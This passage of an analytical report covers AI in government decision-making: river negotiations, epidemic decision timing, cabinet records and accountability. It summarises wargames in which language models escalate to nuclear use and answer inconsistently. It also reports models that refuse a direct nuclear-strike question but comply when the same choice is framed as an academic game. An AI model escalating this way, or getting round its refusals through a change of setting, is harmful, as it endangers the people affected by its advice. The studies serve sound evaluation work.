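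On 16 October, Arizona asked to join Nevada's case, arguing that making the Lower Basin bear the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*). Later that month, Burgum publicly warned the state about the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Interior secretary warns Arizona over Colorado River lawsuit*). In early November, the federal government asked for more time to respond, according to one of the latest reports on the case (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

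### Did the tool fail?

The tool did not produce a deal between the states, if that was its purpose. But a party that can go to court will compare any deal with what it expects to win in court, and a simulation of reservoirs cannot change that expectation.

Suppose the two basins must cut their combined water use by a million acre-feet, and a court would impose the whole cut on the loser. Each side's lawyers think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to lose 400,000 acre-feet on average by going to court, and rejects any settlement that would require a larger cut. Together they will accept cuts of at most 800,000 acre-feet, which is 200,000 too few. Considering another thousand policies would not help if each still required a million acre-feet of cuts.

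A deal would become possible if each side were willing to give up at least 100,000 acre-feet to avoid the cost and delay of a trial, or if the lawyers became less confident. A search could also make a deal possible by finding a policy that needs cuts of only 800,000 acre-feet, perhaps by wasting less water. Information about the river can therefore help when the parties have overlooked something that benefits both, but in this dispute they may have needed information about the law at least as much.

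Given this explanation, most of the criticism of the tool is unfair, but some of it applies to the design. According to the 2023 slides, the website would not show how cuts in the Lower Basin would be divided among water users there. The slides also treated Upper Basin demand as an uncertain condition, like rainfall, rather than something a strategy could reduce. People could therefore use the tool for hours without considering whether the Upper Basin should have to use less, which was one of the main points in dispute between the states. The designers may have had good reasons, since a federal website that let anyone cut Colorado's water could have driven the state away.

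Nobody can say whether the Colorado River dispute would have been worse without the tool, because there is no comparable negotiation in which officials did not use it. The tool clearly helped federal officials draw up options, which they needed once the states had failed to agree. It seems to have been more useful for informing whoever had to decide than for helping the parties agree.

### De Fine Licht's rules and procedures

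*Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (Karl de Fine Licht, 2025) describes a way to make a defensible decision without full agreement. De Fine Licht wrote it for public agencies choosing between AI systems, so applying it to rivers or epidemics goes beyond his claims. An agency first defines its terms and checks whether its values really conflict. It then uses formal rules to remove inferior options, looks for technical changes that would serve several values at once, and uses a fair public procedure to decide how to handle any remaining conflict between basic values.

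The first formal rule removes dominated options. The second, supervaluationism, deals with vague words. "Lost schooling", for example, could mean weeks lost by the average pupil, by pupils about to sit exams, or by the poorest pupils. If one package is worse than another on every reasonable meaning, officials can drop it without settling which meaning is right. The third rule applies Sen's test for a justified choice, so officials can drop any option that is clearly worse than at least one other, even if they cannot rank the rest.

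De Fine Licht's main example is a system that helps the Swedish Public Employment Service decide which jobseekers get support. Its neural network was right 68 per cent of the time, while a simpler model that caseworkers could explain was right 66 per cent. Neither dominates the other, because the neural network is more accurate but the simpler model better fits the agency's legal duty to give reasons. But the service had also tried another explainable model that was right 74 per cent of the time, so on those two criteria the first rule should eliminate the neural network. De Fine Licht suggests the agency might still have reason to keep it, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and the simpler models might not count as AI. That reason would need to go on the list of criteria, where people could challenge it.

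For the conflicts that remain, he proposes a discussion that meets six conditions shared by many theories of fair procedure. The participants then vote or combine their views in some other way. The Swedish service had used none of these procedures when it introduced its system, so the example illustrates the proposal but does not test it. The Colorado dispute allows a rough test.

| Condition | What it requires | The Colorado dispute |
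|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the decision and the reasons for it | The bureau published its methods and offered a public tool, but the states bargained largely in private |
| Relevance | People give reasons that everyone could accept | States relied on rival readings of the law and on their own residents' needs |
| Inclusion | Everyone affected can take part | Tribes, cities, Mexico and environmental groups could join the training, but the seven states led the bargaining |
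| Fair cooperation | People look for common ground and get help with technical matters | The bureau ran six webinars, but nobody could make a state compromise |
| Appeal and revision | People can challenge the decision, and officials can change it | States have gone to court, and the detailed rules last only two years |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the process follows the rules | Federal courts can review the department's decision |

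The formal rules would have helped less than they appear to. Borg had already removed the dominated policies and left 463. The rule for vague words might not have removed the five policies with hidden shortages either. They looked good under one reasonable meaning of "robust" and bad under another, so people had to decide that the worst year mattered.

The conditions also don't specify how to vote. If each of the seven states had one vote, the Upper Basin would win four to three. If votes followed population, the Lower Basin would win easily, because California alone has far more people than the whole Upper Basin. De Fine Licht asks for an appropriate method, but in this dispute choosing the method would nearly amount to choosing the winner. His approach assumes that a fair procedure makes the outcome fair. That persuades only people who accept the procedure before they know the result, and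 the states had never agreed to be bound by one.

The lawsuits are expensive, and the states may spend years on them while the lakes keep falling. But a right of appeal is one of the framework's six conditions, and Nevada is using it to challenge a decision that it considers unlawful. The process failed to produce agreement, but it at least partly met several of the conditions for a government to decide without agreement, give its reasons and let the losers object.

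The ministers are better placed to agree than the states, because they cannot sue one another over whether to close schools and they belong to a government that has to act together. They still have alternatives, such as resigning, leaking or appealing to the prime minister, and each will compare a compromise with those. Hermann and colleagues found that groups without an agreed rule for settling disputes are prone to deadlock, so the ministers should agree, before they see which package is winning, whether a majority or the prime minister will decide. The health minister may find it easier to accept B after losing under a rule that all three chose than after signing a statement that falsely implies nobody lost.

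## Deciding when to stop analysing and act

Once the ministers have agreed who will settle a dispute, they must still choose when to decide. They can nearly always ask for one more forecast, especially when software can produce it with little effort. Whether they should wait depends on how the forecast could change the decision and how much harm the delay would do.

### What a week's wait is worth

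Suppose a new strain of the disease is equally likely to be severe or mild, and ministers measure the total harm to health, schooling and public finances in made-up units. Closing schools and workplaces today causes 40 units of harm whether the strain is severe or mild. Never closing them causes 120 units if the strain is severe and none if it is mild, an average of 60.

A laboratory can tell the ministers for certain in a week whether the virus is mild or severe. If it is mild, they stay open and lose nothing. If it is severe, they close a week late, which adds 20 units to the 40 they would lose by closing today. The average loss from waiting is the average of 0 and 60, which is 30, or 10 units less than closing today. This advantage shrinks as delay becomes more harmful. If a week's delay added 40 units in the severe case, the average loss from waiting would be 40, the same as closing today.

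In general, let *p* be the chance that the virus is severe, *C* the harm done by closing, and *d* the harm that delay adds in the severe case. Waiting does *p*(*C* + *d*) of harm on average, so the ministers should wait only if *d* is less than *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This assumes that closing now is better than never closing, and that closing late is better than leaving a severe virus unchecked. If the chance of severity rose to three-quarters, the limit on *d* would fall from 40 to about 13, and the ministers should close today.

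The calculation also assumes that the laboratory's result would change what they do. If they would close the schools even for a mild virus, they gain nothing by waiting for the result.

### How faster analysis changes the answer

Epidemics grow, so the second week of delay usually does more harm than the first. Suppose the second week adds 40 units of harm, for a total of 60. The table compares the ministers' choices, including some with a less reliable answer.

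| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Never close | 60 |
| Wait two weeks for a certain answer | 50 |
| Close today | 40 |
| Wait one week for an answer that is right 80% of the time | 40 |
| Get an answer today that is right 80% of the time | 32 |
| Wait one week for a certain answer | 30 |
| Get an answer today that is right 90% of the time | 26 |

The ministers should close today if the study takes two weeks, but they should wait for it if software cuts that to one week. A faster tool can therefore be a good reason to hold off, because less is lost by waiting.

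Speed can also make up for some loss of accuracy. An answer today that is right 90 per cent of the time is better than an answer next week that is certain to be right, but one that is right 80 per cent of the time is not. To compare them, the ministers need to know how often the quick answer is wrong, which they may not know for a new disease. Software cannot speed up everything. If infected people take ten days to become seriously ill, nobody can observe after three days how many will.

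### Why leaders dispute the deadline

The loss units combine deaths, schooling and money, so they contain the same value judgements as the weights in a scoring exercise. Suppose delay does 20 units of harm over the first week and 40 over the second, doubling each week. Ministers who accept these figures and every forecast will still set different deadlines if they disagree about how much harm the closure would do.

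| Minister | Cost of closing | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 20 | 7 days |
| Finance | 40 | 11 days |
| Education | 60 | 14 days |

On day nine, the health minister will think the education minister is stalling, and the education minister will think the health minister is hasty, though each is right by their own figures. Their argument about whether the evidence is good enough yet may come from a disagreement about how bad it is to close a school, which they can check by comparing their loss figures.

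### The Carnegie workshop on Taiwan

Military officials often expect AI to save leaders time. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, argued that it could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate. Experts at a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, saw several ways it could do the opposite at the top of a government. For the workshop, described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) invented a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan and asked specialists in technology and the region to work through it. They looked at how AI might affect speed, misperception, group opinion and the balance of power between agencies.

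When the organisers offered the group an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked. They would not trust a recommendation until they understood the reasons for it, and they also wanted to compare it with the views of the people in the room, so the assistant gave them more to examine. AI also produces more material for leaders to check, and some of it may come from the enemy. The group considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials quickly proved it false, public anger could leave them with fewer options.

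Leaders may also struggle to interpret an opponent who uses AI. If China put an AI system in charge of some of its forces, Americans would not know whether an aggressive move was a decision or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed someone than when the accident involved only a human operator.

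The workshop concluded that an AI assistant could stop a group from agreeing too early by arguing against the favoured plan or raising a neglected option. This would take time, but might be worthwhile. The workshop also concluded that if people think the system knows best, they may all defer to it, especially when they are in a hurry. One participant compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend giving leaders practice with a system before a crisis, when there is also time to answer their questions about how it works.

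They also warn that the agency that builds and owns the system could gain influence. The Defense Department has the most money, so it might own the best system, which could make advice to the president more military. Ownership may also affect timing. If the health ministry runs the only epidemic model, its officials can decide when the next forecast arrives and can make a deadline look early or late.

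The workshop is useful for finding possible problems, but nobody timed the participants or compared them with a group that had no AI. The same system could also speed up one part of a crisis and slow another. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could speed up escalation while giving leaders more information than they can absorb.

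### GPT-4 against a human committee

An earlier experiment put a model and a human committee through the same crisis. In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute and the Mercatus Center ran a game about a disabled American destroyer near Taiwan. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that nine people played the deputies who advise the president's most senior officials, while GPT-4 played the same nine roles separately. GPT-4 was given the scenario and instructions but no special training. The game had three turns of about 40 minutes, and staff playing China responded to each committee separately.

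The people concentrated on a few urgent problems and acted boldly. They threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed heavy sanctions and sent warships to escort merchant vessels. GPT-4 tended to recommend defence and diplomacy, and it suggested a much wider range of measures, including evacuation plans and a campaign to keep public support, which the people had not considered. They said afterwards that they would probably have considered, and often adopted, such ideas if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 did not address some questions, and its priorities stayed largely the same as the crisis changed.

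China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it seized the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu and prepared to invade Taiwan. This result is too weak to show that boldness works, because it comes from one game in which China's players were American and not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the game is now mainly of historical interest. Its most practical idea, that a hurried committee could use a model to check for what it has forgotten, has lasted.

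### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Later simulations tested whether models themselves behave differently when time is short. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

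In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in a limited area. In 76 per cent, one side or both threatened a full-scale nuclear attack. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but never chose any of the eight concessions available to them.

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. In two of the games with a deadline, its actions escalated to all-out nuclear war, but only because an accident intensified a strike or threat it had chosen.

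Deadlines may not have caused all of this change. Payne wrote them into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects. The rules also made defeat final when time ran out, which gave a losing player little reason to hold back. 21 games are also too few to establish every pattern. As a precaution, officials could ask a model for advice twice, once with the deadline and once without, and find out why if the advice changes.

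### Newer tests and what they can say about advice

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game matter more than a model's own tendencies. But they do not know why their results differ from Payne's, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the models describe any move instead of choosing from a menu.

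The largest recent test asks single questions instead of playing out a crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. When told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or use more often, by about 8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change.

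The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who has time to ask only once could get alarming or reassuring advice by chance.

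Critics object that such tests reveal little about how people would use AI in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models produce data about models. They also think models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than accepting defeat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the setting also matters. Several of the nine models tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

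This is a strong objection to treating the 95 per cent figure as a forecast of war. A government would probably give a system its own instructions and documents, and officials would read the advice before anyone acted on it. Jensen and colleagues agree that their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use and that governments should test the systems they deploy. But supervision is not enough on its own, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial followed the agent's lean even though they were free to reject it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, wants governments to go further and keep any wargame that uses language models out of planning and crisis response until someone has made an auditable case for its safety.

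No published study appears to have measured whether AI makes a real cabinet hastier or more likely to stall. The workshop collected expectations, the George Mason game had one human committee, and the nuclear simulations tested models. To measure the effect, researchers would need records of when each finding arrived, when the leaders decided, and whether a check they skipped could have changed the decision. They would also need comparable decisions made without AI, which are hard to find because governments rarely face the same crisis twice.

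### Two speeds in the Iran war

A government can use AI to carry out a decision quickly without having thought it through any better. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The American military used Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

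In Defense One's *The National Security Council is missing in action* (2026), a former chair of the National Intelligence Council argues that President Trump decided to go to war without the usual committee review. He notes that the administration had halved the National Security Council's staff to about 150 in 2025. Three weeks into the war, the director of national intelligence declined to tell senators whether her agencies had estimated if and when Iran could threaten the American mainland.

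This is an outsider's inference from public statements, so it doesn't show what advice the president received in private. The usual committees also have faults, such as letting agencies veto options. But a proper review need not take long. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy kept discussions secret but still included all the main departments and consulted outside experts on the Soviet Union. Claude's memo on Iran, though written after the attack, took only minutes. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for having no analysis.

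The ministers could make the same mistake by admiring a system that needs no more than an hour to tell every head teacher to close. Its speed is useful because it lets them wait longer before deciding, but it doesn't affect whether they should close the schools.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

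Accounts of the causes differ. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg they blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026), a critic of the administration, headlined a newsletter about this investigation *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which makes AI sound like the only cause.

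David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

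According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the American military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, and Trump had at first publicly blamed Iran. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not published the results by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

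Some of these accounts are compatible. Petraeus and Bloomberg could both be right, because software can recommend a target that a person then approves. It remains unclear how carefully anyone checked the recommendation, and with what information. If officers could have obtained a recent image of the school in time and did not, the strike was hasty by the definition used for the ministers, regardless of who or what first proposed the target.

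Since the strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help, because software can check for signs that a building is a school as quickly as it can suggest the building as a target. But if the verification software relies on the same outdated records as the targeting software, it will repeat the mistake.

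### A timetable for the ministers

Ministers can guard against both haste and stalling by agreeing a timetable before they know what the evidence will show. In the epidemic, the timetable might look like this, though the thresholds are invented.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Start testing in care homes and sick pay, which all three ministers support. Agree the deadline, the findings that matter, who decides and the default. |
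| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Look at early hospital figures. Close at once if more than 3% of infected people need a hospital bed. |
| Next Monday, 9 a.m. | Read the laboratory's result. Close if the figure is above 3%, stay open if it is below 1%, and debate anything in between. |
| Next Monday, noon | Apply the default if the ministers have not decided. |
| A week later | End the default unless the ministers vote to renew it. |

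The deadline should depend on the harm delay causes, not on when a press conference is scheduled. Merely believing that time is short can make people careless, so an artificial deadline can cause the haste a timetable is meant to prevent. A minister who wants an extension should have to say which finding is missing, when it will arrive and which decision it could change.

Writing down in advance which findings would matter makes it harder for ministers to change the standard later. Otherwise, an education minister who dislikes a figure of 4 per cent might decide that only 5 per cent would justify closing schools. The thresholds should allow for error, and someone should be able to call an early meeting if something unexpected appears, such as a new treatment.

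Taking a reversible step first can be better than either waiting or committing to a full closure. In the earlier calculation, suppose the ministers close everything today, but only for the week the laboratory needs. If the virus is mild, they reopen and lose 10 units. If it is severe, they stay closed and lose the usual 40, with no added harm from delay. The average loss is 25, compared with 30 for waiting.

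This works only if they really reopen. Frightened parents or a nervous cabinet could turn a week's closure into a full one, which means a loss of 40 even if the virus is mild. If the chance of that is one in three, the average loss in the mild case rises from 10 to 20, and the overall average rises to 30. The temporary closure then has no advantage over waiting. The promise to reopen is more believable if the closure ends automatically unless ministers vote to extend it.

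A deadline also needs a default, and somebody with the power to apply it. An expiry date alone did not produce a deal on the Colorado River. But anyone who prefers the default can win by refusing to compromise. If the default is to keep schools open, the education minister has little reason to settle before noon. The ministers could choose a default that none of them likes best, such as closing secondary schools for one week. Leaders facing a human opponent should keep both the deadline and default secret, since an enemy who knew them could wait.

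### Signs of haste and stalling

An official in the meeting can watch for certain signs, but most of them also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The paper contains only one serious option | Haste | Earlier analysis ruled out the others |
| Nobody can explain the deadline | Haste | A court or a law set it, and nobody told the meeting |
| Officials skip a check that would take an hour | Haste | No result of the check could change the choice |
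| Everyone accepts the system's first answer | Haste | They had each reached the same view beforehand |
| A minister requests another forecast without saying what it could change | Stalling | Officials need the figure to carry out a decision already made |
| The deadline has moved twice | Stalling | The laboratory had to repeat a faulty test |
| Measures that everyone supports have not started | Stalling | Parliament must approve the money first |

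AI can make stalling harder to notice because each extra request seems too small to count as a delay. A new forecast may take ten minutes to run and half an hour to discuss, and then someone will think of another assumption to vary. Six rounds of this take four hours. Before each new run, the chair can ask which result would make the ministers choose a different option, and if nobody can name one, the ministers should stop analysing and decide.

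## Recording the decision and who answers for it

Suppose the laboratory finds that 2 per cent of infected people need a hospital bed, which falls between the ministers' two thresholds. The ministers debate the result and vote two to one for targeted protection (B). A year later, a legislative committee may ask whether the choice was wise, a court may ask whether it was lawful, and an inquiry may ask what the ministers knew at the time. All three will depend on the written record from the morning of the vote.

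English courts can overturn a decision if the minister with the power to make it left it to someone else. In 1970 a judge quashed a housing minister's refusal of planning permission because the minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister who adopted a system's recommendation without thinking about it might face the same complaint. The best defence would be a record of the minister's own reasons.

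### What the record should hold

The record should include the exact question officials asked the system, because small changes in wording can change the answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small tests in which researchers asked chatbots for evidence-based advice and varied the politician who would receive it. In one example, swapping a centre-left German politician for a centre-right one reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Other swaps made no such difference, so an official could not have known in advance whether the name mattered.

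Officials also need to keep the model's answer, along with its version and standing instructions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) points out that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question may not produce the same answer twice. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time of an inquiry.

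A list of the options officials removed, with names and reasons, shows whether a department blocked one before the ministers saw it. The ministers should write their reasons themselves, because most analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. The record for the epidemic might fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which package should the country follow until the review in two weeks? |
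| Who decided | The health, education and finance ministers, by majority vote, a rule they agreed a week earlier |
| Systems | Language model: supplier, version, instructions and full answers attached. Epidemic model: version 12, with hospital data up to Friday |
| Options removed | E, by central staff, because B is better on every criterion. An early summer holiday, by the education department, because exam dates could not move |
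| Weights (deaths, schooling, cost) | Health 0.67, 0.17, 0.17; education 0.3, 0.5, 0.2; finance 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Assumption that could change a vote | Health department modellers assumed that 60% of infected people would isolate if they got sick pay. At 75%, the health minister would also prefer B |
| Views before the advice | Health D; education B; finance undecided |
| System's advice | B, or D for a minister who gives deaths more than about 63% of the weight |
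| Decision and reasons | B. "We do not think that preventing 3,000 more deaths justifies £21 billion and five more weeks without school." |
| Dissent | The health minister voted for D and thinks that it does |

An inquiry could see from this page that the advice did not change the health or education minister's mind, but that the finance minister may have decided because of it. It could also ask the modellers why they chose 60 per cent.

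If such a record leaked, ministers would find it difficult to publicly defend decisions they had opposed, as many cabinet systems require them to do. British cabinet minutes usually leave out who argued for what, partly for this reason. Officials may also edit a record to look better once they know how the decision turned out. It would be safer for someone outside the three departments, such as the cabinet secretary, to date and keep the page.

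### Who gets the blame

If 8,000 people die under B, the finance minister can say the system forecast 6,000. The officials who ran it can say they bought a product the supplier had tested. The supplier can say it told users in the contract to check every figure, which shifts responsibility back to the minister. All three statements could be true. Anthropic's chief executive and Palantir made statements of this kind after the strike on the school in Minab.

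Responsibility for government decisions was hard to assign even before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Traditionally, the minister is responsible regardless of who gave the advice. The minister therefore has to answer to the legislature, but the legislature may still be unable to find out what went wrong.

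In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) study AI systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to leaders deciding whether to go to war. When something goes wrong, people usually blame either "design faults" or "user error". Müller et al. think that these arguments about blame overlook the people they call integrators, who fit a system into an existing organisation. Integrators tell the developers what leaders need, make sure the system works alongside other sources of intelligence, and teach leaders how to read its results.

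Their historical example is the Japanese navy's codes in the Second World War. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway, so they had the island broadcast a false report that it was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess. Müller and colleagues argue that better training would have led the Japanese to use several codewords for the same place. Training was not the only weakness, since the Americans had already broken part of the cipher. Still, a system can fail because of habits that its designers never see and its users think are safe.

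AI advice on going to war is harder to judge than a code. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, but when a leader starts a war on bad advice, nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. The epidemic has the same problem, because the country will never see how many people would have died under a general closure (D). A legislature therefore has to judge the ministers largely by how they decided, which it can do only if they kept a record.

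Adding integrators to the list could give ministers one more group to blame. To avoid this, the record should name the person who made each particular choice, such as setting the system's instructions or deciding which option it would display first.

### Stating the weights

Explicit weights could make ministers easier to hold to account. Nobody can test a minister's claim that every life matters. But a legislator who saw the health minister's implied price of £16 million per death prevented could ask why the minister had turned down cheaper ways to save lives. The minister could not reply that the system made the decision, because the record shows that its recommendation depended on the weights.

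The obvious reply is that ministers will avoid stating weights because opponents could use them this way. The software would still need numbers, so an official would have to supply them. The public might then be worse informed than before, because the ranking would look rigorous but people would have no way to tell whose values produced it.

Both arguments about incentives seem right to me. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring a record for major decisions, but only with as much precision as the choice needs. For example, each minister could record whether their weight on deaths is above or below 63 per cent. A blank entry would at least show that the minister had declined to answer.

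Even published weights may not determine what happens to people. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service in which a politician chooses an algorithm and caseworkers make the final decision about each jobseeker. The politician scores each algorithm on its main task plus a weighted sum of social effects, such as a change in women's unemployment. If caseworkers can freely ignore the algorithm's recommendations, the politician has no control over those effects. Even if caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations, a politician who doesn't allow for those changes can pick the wrong algorithm.

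In this case, the person checking the system can defeat the aims of the politician who answers for it, even though human checks are often supposed to guarantee accountability. Officials who decide which workers get sick pay could defeat the ministers' priorities in the same way, so the record should include how much freedom those officials have.

### The South Korean debate

In October 2026 South Korean politicians argued publicly about a president's use of a chatbot. The argument began on 20 October, when the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. Heads of investigative bodies had not usually attended such meetings. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his government, and that attending would undermine its independence.

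Lee replied on X the next day with a post headed "I asked Gemini" (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). According to the answer he posted from Google's chatbot, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agency and the Prosecution Service under the president's authority. The answer also described the objection as sophistry (Segye Ilbo, 2026, *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령*). Critics asked why the president had used a private company's AI in a legal dispute instead of an official legal opinion.

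Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won reported getting a warning that attendance could make the agency seem less independent, and Yoon Sang-hyun reported being told that regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Others used Gemini's answers to argue that Lee's criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office, should resume.

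Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics had basic facts wrong. His office said he had checked the law with AI and had not asked it how to govern. The office also said he had made the same case at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, Segye Ilbo reported. Lee had been calling for such attendance since January. This is good evidence that his view did not come from the answer he posted, though he still used it to support one side of a political argument.

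The answers need not contradict one another. The law can put an agency under the president even if its head's presence in cabinet makes people doubt its independence. Lawyers can check whether the law does so. Whether the head should attend cabinet depends partly on how much independence matters compared with presidential oversight, which is a value conflict. To test Na's accusation, people would need the exact questions each side asked.

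*Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts Lee with President Trump, who said in September that he used AI but did not want to say how. Lee's openness gave his opponents something to attack, so other leaders may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

### Joanna Bryson's answers

During the controversy, a South Korean journalist asked Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, how anyone could tell whether a president was in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026) replied in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is no simple way to monitor this. She added that the more important a person's decisions are, the more they need to be surrounded by institutions that hold power to account.

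The second question was whether using a chatbot for research differs in principle from displaying its answer to win an argument. Bryson said people should always state where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder, because their answers may not come from the sources they cite. People can still check whether a source supports the claim, but someone has to set aside time to do it. As an example of good practice, she mentioned one of her slides that showed an AI-generated image with her prompt and the system's name.

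She said that fluent answers can lead anyone, not only politicians, to trust AI too much, though she thought people were starting to understand this. On sensitive executive decisions, she said that a leader who uses AI must follow both the rules for using AI well and the separate rules for making such decisions well. Asked what rules for leaders should depend on, she gave much the same answer but added that leaders must consider cybersecurity and espionage. When she cannot easily find what she wants, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries.

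Her advice about sources would have helped in South Korea, because publishing the questions would have let people judge whether the questions were biased. But she did not directly say whether a president may use a chatbot's answer to lend authority to an argument. She also left open who should check a president's sources. An opposition party has a motive to do so, though in this case its politicians mostly produced chatbot answers of their own.

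### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in the American military, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI use respects free speech, privacy and other constitutional protections. It also requires that systems be tested and that people be able to monitor and correct them.

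The memorandum does not require anyone to record what an AI system advised or how the advice affected a decision, and it does not mention advice to the president. It states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. But it ordered further policies within 90 days, including reporting requirements and a classified annex, which could fill some of these gaps.

The new national security memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that came with a more detailed framework. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, that framework banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum contains no equivalent.

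*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate and somewhat more favourable assessments by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change because both memorandums keep people responsible for what AI systems do, but he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to apply the policy. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, wants Congress to write the main protections into law.

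### The CRAFT principles

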